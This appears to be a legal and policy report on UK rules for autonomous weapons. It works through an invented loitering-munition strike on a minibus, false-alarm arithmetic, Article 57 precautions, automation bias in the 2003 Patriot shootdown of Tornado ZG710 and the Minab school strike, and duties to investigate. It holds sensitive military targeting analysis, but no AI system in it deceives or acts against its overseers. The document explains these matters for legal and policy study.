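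No treaty sets the error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, and judges have had trouble setting one for older weapons. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre line in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it. A court would need evidence of what a weapon can do in the conditions in which it was used before calling a 2% or 6% error rate indiscriminate.

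A major who expects the munitions to hit nearly two civilian vehicles ought to weigh the resulting deaths in judging proportionality, just as the major would weigh expected deaths from blast. The proportionality rule concerns incidental harm, which ordinarily means harm to people near a military target, but the munition dived on the minibus itself. On a narrow reading, neither rule would cover the five deaths, because the major did not aim at civilians and the deaths were not incidental to hitting something else. That reading is hard to defend when the mistakes come at a known rate, because the major can then expect such deaths. Article 57 in any case requires "constant care" to spare civilians, whether or not their deaths count as incidental.

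### From 2% to one in six

The major heard one figure, "2%". Suppose that the area holds 10 armoured vehicles and 90 civilian ones, and that the munitions examine each vehicle once. The model recognises 90% of the armoured vehicles, which gives nine correct attacks. It also wrongly flags 2% of the civilian vehicles, which gives 1.8 mistaken attacks on average. If the operator aborts none of them, the munitions make an average of 10.8 attacks, and one in six is on a civilian vehicle.

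Both figures are correct. The 2% is the share of civilian vehicles that the model mistakes for armour, but the major needed the share of attacks that would hit civilian vehicles, which also depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for every armoured one. With 90 civilian vehicles in the area, there is about an 84% chance that the model flags at least one of them (1 − 0.98^90, if the errors are independent). Unless the operator could be relied on to stop a wrong attack, the major should have gone ahead only if prepared to accept that at least one was likely.

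If the update raised the false-alarm rate to 6%, the expected number of wrong attacks would rise to 5.4, or three in eight of all attacks. But the model would flag 14.4 vehicles on average, and the battlegroup has only 12 munitions. They would probably run out after four or five wrong attacks and about seven correct ones, so the share would still be three in eight. Munitions meant for tanks would have been used on civilian vehicles, so even a commander who cared only about destroying tanks would have wanted to know about the change.

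The proportions also shift when the model stays the same and the traffic changes. The following figures ignore the limit of 12 munitions.

| Situation | False-alarm rate | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share of attacks on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 armoured and 90 civilian vehicles | 2% | 9 | 1.8 | 17% |
| The same vehicles after a bad update | 6% | 9 | 5.4 | 38% |
| Another 90 civilian vehicles drive through | 2% | 9 | 3.6 | 29% |
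| Eight of the armoured vehicles have left | 2% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| The major excludes a busy road, leaving 9 armoured and 30 civilian vehicles | 2% | 8.1 | 0.6 | 7% |

Assuming that each vehicle is examined only once is generous, because a dozen munitions circling for half an hour could look at the same minibus several times, with a chance of error each time. With three independent looks, a 2% error rate per look becomes nearly 6% per vehicle, so an unchanged model could do about as much damage as the badly updated one. Real looks are not independent, because a model that identifies a minibus correctly once will tend to do so again from a similar angle. The true figure would be between 1.8 and 5.3 wrong attacks, and only testing could narrow that range.

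To weigh proportionality, the major needs to count people as well as vehicles. If civilian vehicles in the area carry three people on average, 1.8 wrong attacks would endanger about five people and 5.4 would endanger about 16. Destroying nine tanks that are about to overrun a surrounded company might justify a serious risk to five civilians. The same risk would be much harder to justify for nine parked vehicles that the enemy had no immediate use for. If eight of the ten armoured vehicles have gone, the major should expect to hit as many civilian vehicles as military ones, and very few commanders could call that proportionate.

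### What a reasonable commander would have asked

A commander doesn't need statistical training to ask "2% of what?", and the answer raises the question of how many civilian vehicles are in the area. The battlegroup would have needed that number before shelling the area too, because a major with no estimate of the traffic couldn't have judged proportionality for any weapon.

The major should also have asked when, where and on which version of the software the 2% error rate had been measured. In the invented case, an honest answer would have been that the figure predated the untested update. Nobody had measured the rate since the update, so the major could not have learned that it was now 6%, if it was. But the answer would have shown that the battlegroup did not know the error rate of the weapon it was about to use.

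Where the commander uses the system matters because British models may soon learn from the war in Ukraine. In August 2026 the UK became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Such data should be very good for recognising Russian armour in Ukraine, but a false-alarm rate measured on Ukrainian roads may not hold elsewhere.

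The commander can also ask what the munition does when it loses its signal or the enemy jams it. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian interference, and western officials described one theory, that the drones were aimed at an oil facility in Russia and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Whatever the cause, the drones ended up well outside the intended area. The major's limit of 12 square kilometres would give little protection if jamming could carry a munition over the boundary.

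When nobody can supply an error rate, a commander can still work out what rate would be too high. With 10 armoured and 90 civilian vehicles in the area, about half the attacks would hit civilian vehicles if the system mistook 10% of them for armoured ones. The major could ask the supplier or the Army's own technical staff whether they could rule out that rate on local vehicles. If they could not, the major would have a strong reason to use something else.

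It would be unfair to expect all of this from an unprepared major. In its reply to the Lords, the UK Government agreed that proper training is essential before anyone operates autonomous weapons or takes operational command of them, though it said operators need not know as much as a software engineer. It also committed to ensuring, through its system of checks, that commanders and operators understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the systems under their authority. An Army that gives a major only a munition and a single percentage has not met that commitment, and some of the responsibility moves up to whoever ran the training and wrote the briefing. The major still has a duty under Article 57, because asking questions was feasible. The Protocol also requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, so the major should have had someone to ask.

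### Limits the major could have set

Besides launching or not launching, the major could have launched with tighter limits. Changing the shape of the area would probably have been most effective. If 60 of the 90 civilian vehicles were on one main road with only one armoured vehicle among them, excluding the road would have cut the expected wrong attacks from 1.8 to 0.6 and the correct attacks by about one. The major could also have narrowed the target type from "armoured vehicles" to tanks, if the model could distinguish them from other armoured vehicles, or launched at night when traffic was light.

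Many recognition models give a confidence score, and the user or maker can set the score at which the munition attacks. With a higher threshold, the munition misses more armoured vehicles but hits fewer civilian ones. Suppose the munitions encounter 10 armoured vehicles and 90 civilian ones, and at a higher threshold they recognise 70% of the armoured vehicles and wrongly flag 0.5% of the civilian ones. They would make, on average, seven correct attacks and 0.45 wrong ones, so about 6% of their attacks would hit civilian vehicles. The commander would need to know that the setting existed, and somebody would need to have tested the munition at that threshold.

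Sending fewer munitions at a time is cruder but needs no technical knowledge. If the major had launched three and checked the results before launching more, the battlegroup would have had some evidence of how the updated model behaved among local traffic. The major could also have required the operator to approve each attack, instead of giving the operator 20 seconds to stop it. Whether this would have saved the minibus depends on how well people check machines under time pressure.

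All these limits have drawbacks, usually delay or tanks that escape, and Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. A battlegroup under attack may have no time to launch in batches. But excluding a road from a search area takes minutes at most, and a major who set no such limit would need to explain why.

### When the attack must stop

A commander still has duties after approving the launch. Under Article 57, an attack must be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The UK said in 1998 that it understood this rule to apply only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack.

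In the invented case, the operator has that authority for each dive, and the major has it for the whole operation. If the alert showed a recognisable minibus, the operator had to abort. If it showed only the words "armoured vehicle" and a confidence score, the mistake may never have become apparent to the operator, and the question of responsibility moves to whoever designed the alert and whoever accepted it.

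The major has to react to changes across the area. If a drone overhead shows that the armour has left, or that a column of refugees has turned on to the road, the assessment on which the major approved the launch no longer holds. If the major learned of the strike on the minibus while other munitions were still circling, that strike was the strongest reason to stop. Even at a 2% rate the major should have expected about two wrong attacks in a dozen, so a single one does not prove that the model had changed. But a major who had not expected any mistakes could not carry on. The major should have suspended the attack until someone established whether the munition had mistaken one odd vehicle for armour or was treating all minibuses as armour.

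The duty to cancel has little effect unless someone is monitoring the attack. The Protocol requires constant care, though it does not require a commander to follow every munition on a screen. A major who arranged to receive no updates for 30 minutes would struggle to show such care. Some munitions cannot receive an abort order once their data link fails. The major could not then cancel the attack in practice, and so would have needed to be more certain before launch.

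A careful estimate of the traffic may still be roughly right after half an hour, but information can go stale over much longer periods without anyone noticing. War on the Rocks recounts allegations that an American strike on a school in Iran relied on out-of-date data, after an algorithm had reportedly identified the target and human checks had missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. Even with a perfectly tested model, a battlegroup's calculation would be wrong if its map of civilian traffic dated from before a nearby town filled with displaced people.

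### The Government's promise of human involvement

Government policy on human involvement applies on top of these legal duties but is much less precise. The Ministry of Defence set it out in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy statement on its use of AI. The statement allowed the Ministry to put AI into weapons but required "context-appropriate human involvement", without setting a minimum. In 2023 an MP asked James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, to agree that weapons should always be under direct human control. He repeated the 2022 wording instead, Forces News reported.

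*Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee report of December 2023, called on the Government to define a weapon as "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and lethally attack targets with no more input from its operator. Weapons with varying degrees of autonomy in these functions would be "partially" autonomous. The committee also wanted human control at every stage of a system's life, and operators with enough technical knowledge and confidence to override the machine. It accepted that the right amount of control was hard to define because it depends on factors such as how transparent the system is, how well trained the operator is, and where and for how long the system is used.

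The UK Government replied in February 2024. It agreed with much of the report, including the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It refused to adopt the definitions, mainly because campaigners and other states might use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons. It also objected that a definition based on what a system could do might include systems whose users prevented them from behaving autonomously.

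The reply explains that the amount of "context-appropriate" human involvement depends on the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks of its behaviour. A fast air-defence weapon might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. "Human involvement" covers decisions that qualified people make throughout a system's life to influence, direct or limit what it does. The Government's list of controls during use includes the targeting process and the setting of the system's parameters. By that definition, a major who chooses an area, a target type and a duration is already providing human involvement. The Government has made a much firmer commitment on nuclear weapons, promising human political control at all times, whatever use it makes of AI.

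The refusal to define terms affects what Britain's claim to have no fully autonomous weapons means. According to the Financial Times, a British submission to the UN in 2024 described these as weapons that work with no "context-appropriate human involvement", or for which no person is responsible and accountable. It stated that the UK has none and does not plan to develop any. But the Government decides how much involvement a context calls for, so any weapon it regards as properly supervised falls outside the description. The invented munition, which attacks if the operator does nothing for 20 seconds, would probably be fully autonomous under the Lords' definition, but the Government could still deny that it was.

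In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence started a review that some reports have linked to the rules on human control. But its call for evidence, *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), was mainly about safety and operational regulations for developing, testing, making and deploying these systems. The stated aim was a regulatory environment "as permissive and simple as possible". The call did not mention the policy on human involvement, but it invited evidence about any other policy that adds time or cost, so a manufacturer could have complained about human approval. The call closed in March. In July Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told MPs about the review but announced no findings, according to the UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. The Ministry does not appear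 to have published a result since.

In late May 2026, after a drone industry summit in Riga, Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop. But he said Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. He added that some British missiles could already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. The newspaper also reported that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional.

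Carns insisted that his remarks were consistent with government policy. Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana*, a Spanish news agency report, said it was unclear whether they marked an official change. His claim had some basis, because the 2022 statement never required humans to always choose targets, although Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described officials as considering whether to lift such requirements. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing humans from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility and foreseeability. The newspaper reported that experts in her field knew of no specific British commitment that explicitly banned doing so.

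Making human involvement optional would go further than Carns did, at least if it meant that nobody had to set limits or supervise. A weapon used that way would meet the Government's own description of a fully autonomous one, and the UK would have to withdraw what it told the UN in 2024. Removing only the operator's chance to abort would be easier to reconcile with the policy, because the Ministry could point to the commander who chose the area. But nobody could then notice the minibus in time, so the major would legally have to treat the model's false-alarm rate as the rate at which civilians would actually be hit.

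These duties may yet change. In *The Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026, the Ministry promised policy frameworks on dependable AI and on the responsible use of AI. The plan also gives £100 million over four years to Taskforce RAID, whose tasks include swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems. Requiring a human to approve every attack would slow a swarm badly, so the new frameworks will have to deal with area approval in some form.

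The official wording stayed the same after the prime minister and defence secretary changed that summer. In a parliamentary answer reported around the start of December 2026, Pollard again promised context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He also told MPs that the UK had joined a consensus at the UN on preparing an instrument about how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. The states involved have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. They work by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among the five countries that voted in October against a General Assembly call for negotiations, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*.

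The Ministry could fairly claim that the minibus strike complied with its policy on human involvement, since a major set the limits and an operator could abort. Compliance would not settle whether the major took feasible precautions. If the major had time to ask what the 2% referred to but launched 12 munitions over 90 civilian vehicles without asking, they probably did not take such precautions.

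## Whether a human supervisor can catch the machine's mistakes

The minibus strike could comply with British policy partly because an operator had 20 seconds to abort it. If operators reliably stop wrong attacks, the munition's false alarms matter much less, and an operator who lets one through bears some responsibility. If operators seldom stop them, the abort button is nearly useless, and much of the responsibility moves to the people who counted it as a safeguard. In 2003, a weapon killed two RAF airmen even though its crew had a minute to decide.

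### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at a little under 18,000 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry.

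Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects by how they fly and by other signs, including whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

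The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. Ground crew had checked the system before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

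Almost everything the crew could check agreed with the computer. The missing reply must have looked like confirmation, but it was not independent evidence, because the computer had used it as one of its signs of a hostile missile. A supervisor who checks a machine against the information it has already used will tend to repeat its mistake.

The Board concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats and neglected the specific threats from Iraq and how to recognise false alarms.

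The Board listed eight contributory factors, from the crew's training to the route planned for the Tornado. It criticised the computer's criteria as far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of reflecting the known Iraqi threat. Hansard (2004) records the Government's conclusion that "no single cause was to blame". But people were still responsible for the accident. They chose the broad criteria, let the battery operate without its communications equipment, and planned return routes without taking account of where the Patriots were. The published summary does not name them.

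American units fired Patriots at 11 targets in the main phase of the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two (18%) were friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable rate, but a highly automated weapon with human supervisors has made mistakes on this scale in war.

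The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. A crew did decide to fire on the Tornado, but a human decision to fire adds little protection when the people making it have learned to accept the computer's classification.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) examines how automation turned air-defence soldiers from operators into supervisors. The US Army's inquiry into the 2003 Patriot shootdowns recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise the job required. Hawley (2017), the engineering psychologist who led the Army's efforts to keep Patriot operators vigilant after 2003, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

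### What experiments have measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

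*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 in the UK. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by a few visible features, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. After most answers, they received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

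Participants changed 23% of these answers. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those who knew a little more about 25%, and those who knew most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge made people trust the AI more and a lot made them trust it less. Most other factors had small effects. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points. These rates measure reliance but do not by themselves measure error, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct.

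In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. They based the accuracy results on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by eye.

| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
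| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI's advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when told that the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when told that the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

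The 3.9% figure makes the cadets look better, but it includes trials in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% figure is more useful for judging a supervisor because it is the chance that the person follows the machine when it is wrong. It is still less than half the figure for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but concede that they cannot prove it. The cadets answered three years later, after AI tools had become much more common, and got 77% of their practice answers right, against 52% for the public. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets were volunteers who took the test as part of a university course, not in combat. They rejected correct advice as often as the public did, although the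 experiment could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

Cadets also lack the experience of serving officers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests on non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers, and describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The study does not measure how a British sergeant or captain would perform, or how anyone performs after months of correct alerts.

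### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has investigated, but by mid-October it had not released its report, and officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg.

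On their account, human error came first. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American targeting database still listed it as one. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. Staff then prepared targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helped them do hours of work in minutes. Some of them expected Maven to flag old or conflicting intelligence, but it did not. The teams that assess the risk to civilians had not reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

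There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school, so the early allegation that an algorithm had identified the target goes beyond the reported findings. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed the government is responsible for the quality of Maven's input data, but said users can come to expect more of a system than its contract covers.

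The staff at Minab relied on the software for a check it was not performing. People in the invented battlegroup could also rely on a check that nobody was performing, even if the software had no fault. The major might count on the operator to spot a minibus, while the operator assumes that the major chose an area with few civilians in it.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone" because it protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the blame for both fell on the people at the controls.

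Experiments on blame only partly support her. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports a different result for a story about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and partly excused the people who worked with it. The minibus strike is more like the car crashes, because the operator had an alert and a button, which gave them a visible chance to prevent the deaths. If the public reacted as it did to the car crashes, it would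 put most of the blame on the operator.

The Board in the Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. It looked for causes in their training, their equipment and the instructions others had given them, rather than treating the crew as a crumple zone. Because the Board was investigating causes and the crew belonged to another country's army, the inquiry is weak evidence of how a British court martial or newspaper would treat a British operator.

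The term "automation bias" can make over-reliance sound like a personal failing. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, a commentary from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, places the main risk of military AI in how people use and over-rely on it. That may be true, but the Patriot crew relied on their system because the US Army had trained them to. Kahn and colleagues accept that if procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies higher up the organisation.

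JSP 936 offers the operator some protection, because it does not make the operator solely responsible for a system's behaviour. In its cover note, the Ministry of Defence also bases the policy on "meaningful human control (and therefore human responsibility and accountability)". Meaningful human control means that people know enough about a system, and have enough influence over it, to answer for its effects. The word "therefore" makes responsibility depend on control. An operator who had no means of recognising the minibus had very little control, and by the Ministry's own reasoning should carry very little responsibility.

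However, "not solely" still leaves the operator with a share of the responsibility, and the policy contains no method for working out how large that share is. It also does not bind prosecutors. It is useful in practice because it gives the operator's lawyer a reason to ask for the names of everyone else who contributed.

### The 20 seconds

None of this evidence shows that 20 seconds is too short. Participants in the experiments had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each aircraft, and the cadets usually resisted bad advice. Most people would need only a moment with a clear live picture of a minibus to see that it was not a tank. The Patriot crew had a minute, but they saw the Tornado only as a symbol. Extra time helps if there is something to look at or someone to ask. In 20 seconds an operator can look at an image but probably cannot call another unit or find out whether an ambulance has been reported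 on that road.

What the operator saw therefore matters more than how long the operator had. Kahn and her co-authors left the harder rounds out of their accuracy analysis because one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, and participants could not verify the advice. An operator whose alert showed only a label and a score could not verify it either, and could only abort everything, abort nothing or guess.

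If the operator let through 8.3% of the 1.8 expected attacks on civilian vehicles, the rate at which the cadets accepted wrong advice, the figure would fall by more than nine-tenths, to about 0.15. At the public's rate of 18.2%, it would fall to about 0.3. An operator who could see only a label might let all 1.8 through.

Even the 0.15 is probably optimistic, because the experiment and the abort window have opposite defaults. Participants gave their own answer first and had to act to follow the AI, whereas the munition's operator had to act to stop it. An operator who hesitated, looked away or could not decide had in effect agreed to the attack. The experiment did not test what happens when people fail to act. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, so an operator might well feel safer letting a doubtful attack continue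 than aborting one on what turns out to be a tank.

The operator would also learn to trust the alerts, because about five in six would be correct. There is a 40% chance that the first five would all be correct. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from trusting automation too much when it was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate model can therefore make the supervisor worse at catching its mistakes, though there would be fewer to catch.

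The munitions might also find several vehicles at once. Twelve munitions making 10.8 attacks in half an hour would produce an alert about every three minutes if the attacks were evenly spread. But if they all reached a busy junction together, two might send alerts at the same moment, leaving the operator ten seconds for each. The operator would have the full window in the specification only when nothing else needed attention.

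### Designs and training that help

The best-supported advice is to make people check for themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to question a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A confidence score of 94% is easy to read but gives the operator nothing to check. An alert could show the operator the camera image and ask what the vehicle is before revealing the model's answer.

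The evidence for making the operator approve each attack is less direct, because neither experiment compared the two defaults. The munition would keep circling until the operator confirmed the target, so doubt or distraction would only cause a delay. A delay would probably have corrected the error in the Tornado case, but the Patriot crew had a reason to hurry because they believed a missile was about to hit them. A loitering munition can usually wait, although waiting uses up its battery or fuel, and the operator cannot confirm anything once the data link fails.

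*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a mixture of training, design and organisational rules. One of its case studies compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the US Navy's AEGIS and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The recommendations come from studying accidents and were not tested in trials.

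Training should include the machine's mistakes, since the Board blamed the Patriot crew's lack of practice with false alarms. The West Point results are encouraging on this point, but the cadets also trusted an adviser much more when they heard that it had been extensively tested. A commander would want this, provided the information is true. If the battlegroup told its operator that the munition had passed its trials, and nobody mentioned the untested update, a well-trained operator could have been more easily misled than a careless one. Under JSP 936 each major defence organisation must nominate someone to ensure that staff working with AI are suitably qualified for the particular AI they use, so there should be an identifiable person responsible for this failure too.

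The Army could measure how well its operators use the abort button. It could send them realistic alerts at the speed of a real operation, include some minibuses and ambulances that the model had wrongly labelled, and count how many of these mistakes the operators stopped. If they stopped all 30 planted mistakes, the Army could be about 95% confident that they would miss no more than one in ten. It would have to repeat the test after any change to the alert, and with both tired and rested soldiers. A project team that had never run such a test could not fairly blame the operator for missing the minibus.

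## Investigating a harmful strike, and denying that it happened

Before a court can decide who is liable for the five deaths, someone has to establish that a British munition hit the minibus, and why. The battlegroup may not know at first that its munition hit a minibus. The munition transmitted a report that its target was an armoured vehicle, then dived and stopped transmitting, so the first sign of a mistake might be a relative coming to the gate of a base or a photograph posted online.

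### From the battlegroup to the service police

The battlegroup would normally report a suspected wrongful death up the chain of command, eventually to the headquarters in Britain that runs overseas operations. Meanwhile, it should preserve the evidence by setting aside the unused munitions, copying the control station's logs before anything overwrites them, and photographing the wreck if soldiers can reach it. A commander can also order a quick inquiry, based mostly on statements and recordings.

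How a harmful strike is investigated depends largely on the people involved, because there is little set procedure. According to an independent consultant's findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), targeting policy emphasises record-keeping but does not define who investigates civilian harm, how, or to what standard. The job could fall to intelligence staff, lawyers, service police or operational commanders, and no formal mechanism coordinates them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the forces had systems for tracking casualties, investigating them and compensating families, but these have fallen into disuse.

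Under section 113 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, a commanding officer must alert the service police on learning of circumstances that would suggest to a reasonable person that someone under their command may have committed a listed serious offence, such as manslaughter or a war crime. "May have" is a low threshold, but here the major's own superior applies it and could share the blame. If that superior has seen only a log entry for a destroyed armoured vehicle, nothing in it suggests an offence.

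The most serious cases go to the Defence Serious Crime Command, which since December 2022 has investigated grave crimes across all three services from outside the ordinary chain of command. This independence matters because the UK has lost a case over it before. In *Al-Skeini*, which concerned Iraqis who died in Basra, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that some British inquiries had stayed within the chain of command and relied only on statements from the soldiers involved.

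The purpose of a Service Inquiry is to learn lessons, not to identify offenders. Section 343 of the *Armed Forces Act 2006* provides for these inquiries, and the regulations under it require one when someone subject to service law dies and the forces could learn something important that is not already apparent. The minibus passengers were civilians, so that rule does not apply to their deaths, but the Army could still choose to hold an inquiry. The Ministry of Defence's *Service inquiries*, a chapter of its manual of service law, requires legal advice before any decision on whether to hold one.

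Officers within a military chain of command convene all Service Inquiries except those of the Defence Safety Authority (DSA). A DSA inquiry would suit the minibus strike best, because the likely causes include a purchase and a software update that the battlegroup did not control. *RA1420 Issue 8*, a Ministry of Defence rule for military aviation, also obliges the organisations it covers to support an inquiry fully. That might bind the munition's maker if the Ministry classes the munition as an aircraft, but probably not the US firm that trained the model. In a 2024 proposal to amend the rule, the Ministry told panels to avoid explicitly attributing blame and to aim to report in about six months.

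In 2003 the Army generally opened a board of inquiry only after its criminal investigators had reported, while the Navy and the RAF started both investigations at once. If the Army waited like that now, the supplier might have replaced the model several times before anyone examined the version used in the strike.

The passengers' families would also have no inquest. English coroners investigate overseas deaths when the body is brought back to England, as the Chief Coroner's *Guidance No 7 A Cadre of Coroners for service deaths* (2026) explains for service personnel. If the same munition had killed a British soldier, the soldier's family could expect a public hearing in England.

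### The legal duty to investigate

The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people alleged to have committed "grave breaches", the most serious war crimes, and to bring them before their own courts. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches and, where appropriate, to start disciplinary or criminal proceedings. These duties arise when a crime is suspected, and a genuine mistake is not a grave breach. But the Army could not honestly call the minibus strike a mistake until it had established facts such as what the major knew about the 2% error rate.

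Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. Where the Convention applies abroad, Article 2 requires an effective investigation when a state's forces kill someone, even if nobody yet suspects a crime. The leading judgment on air strikes is *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), from the European Court of Human Rights.

On 4 September 2009, near Kunduz in Afghanistan, a German colonel ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The strike killed many people who had gathered around the tankers. Rights and Security International's *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives estimates of 14 to 142 people killed, including 14 to 113 civilians. Two of the dead were Abdul Hanan's sons, aged 8 and 12. He complained that Germany had not investigated the strike properly.

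The European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had owed the applicant an investigation that met the Convention's standards. It relied on "special features" of the case: Germany had exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops, international and German law already required it to investigate, and the Afghan authorities were legally barred from opening a case. The court then tested whether the investigation was adequate, prompt, reasonably quick and independent, and unanimously found no violation.

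Germany succeeded largely because its prosecutors could check the colonel's statement that he had believed only insurgents were at the tankers. They had recordings of the radio traffic between his command post and the American pilots, and infrared images from the aircraft.

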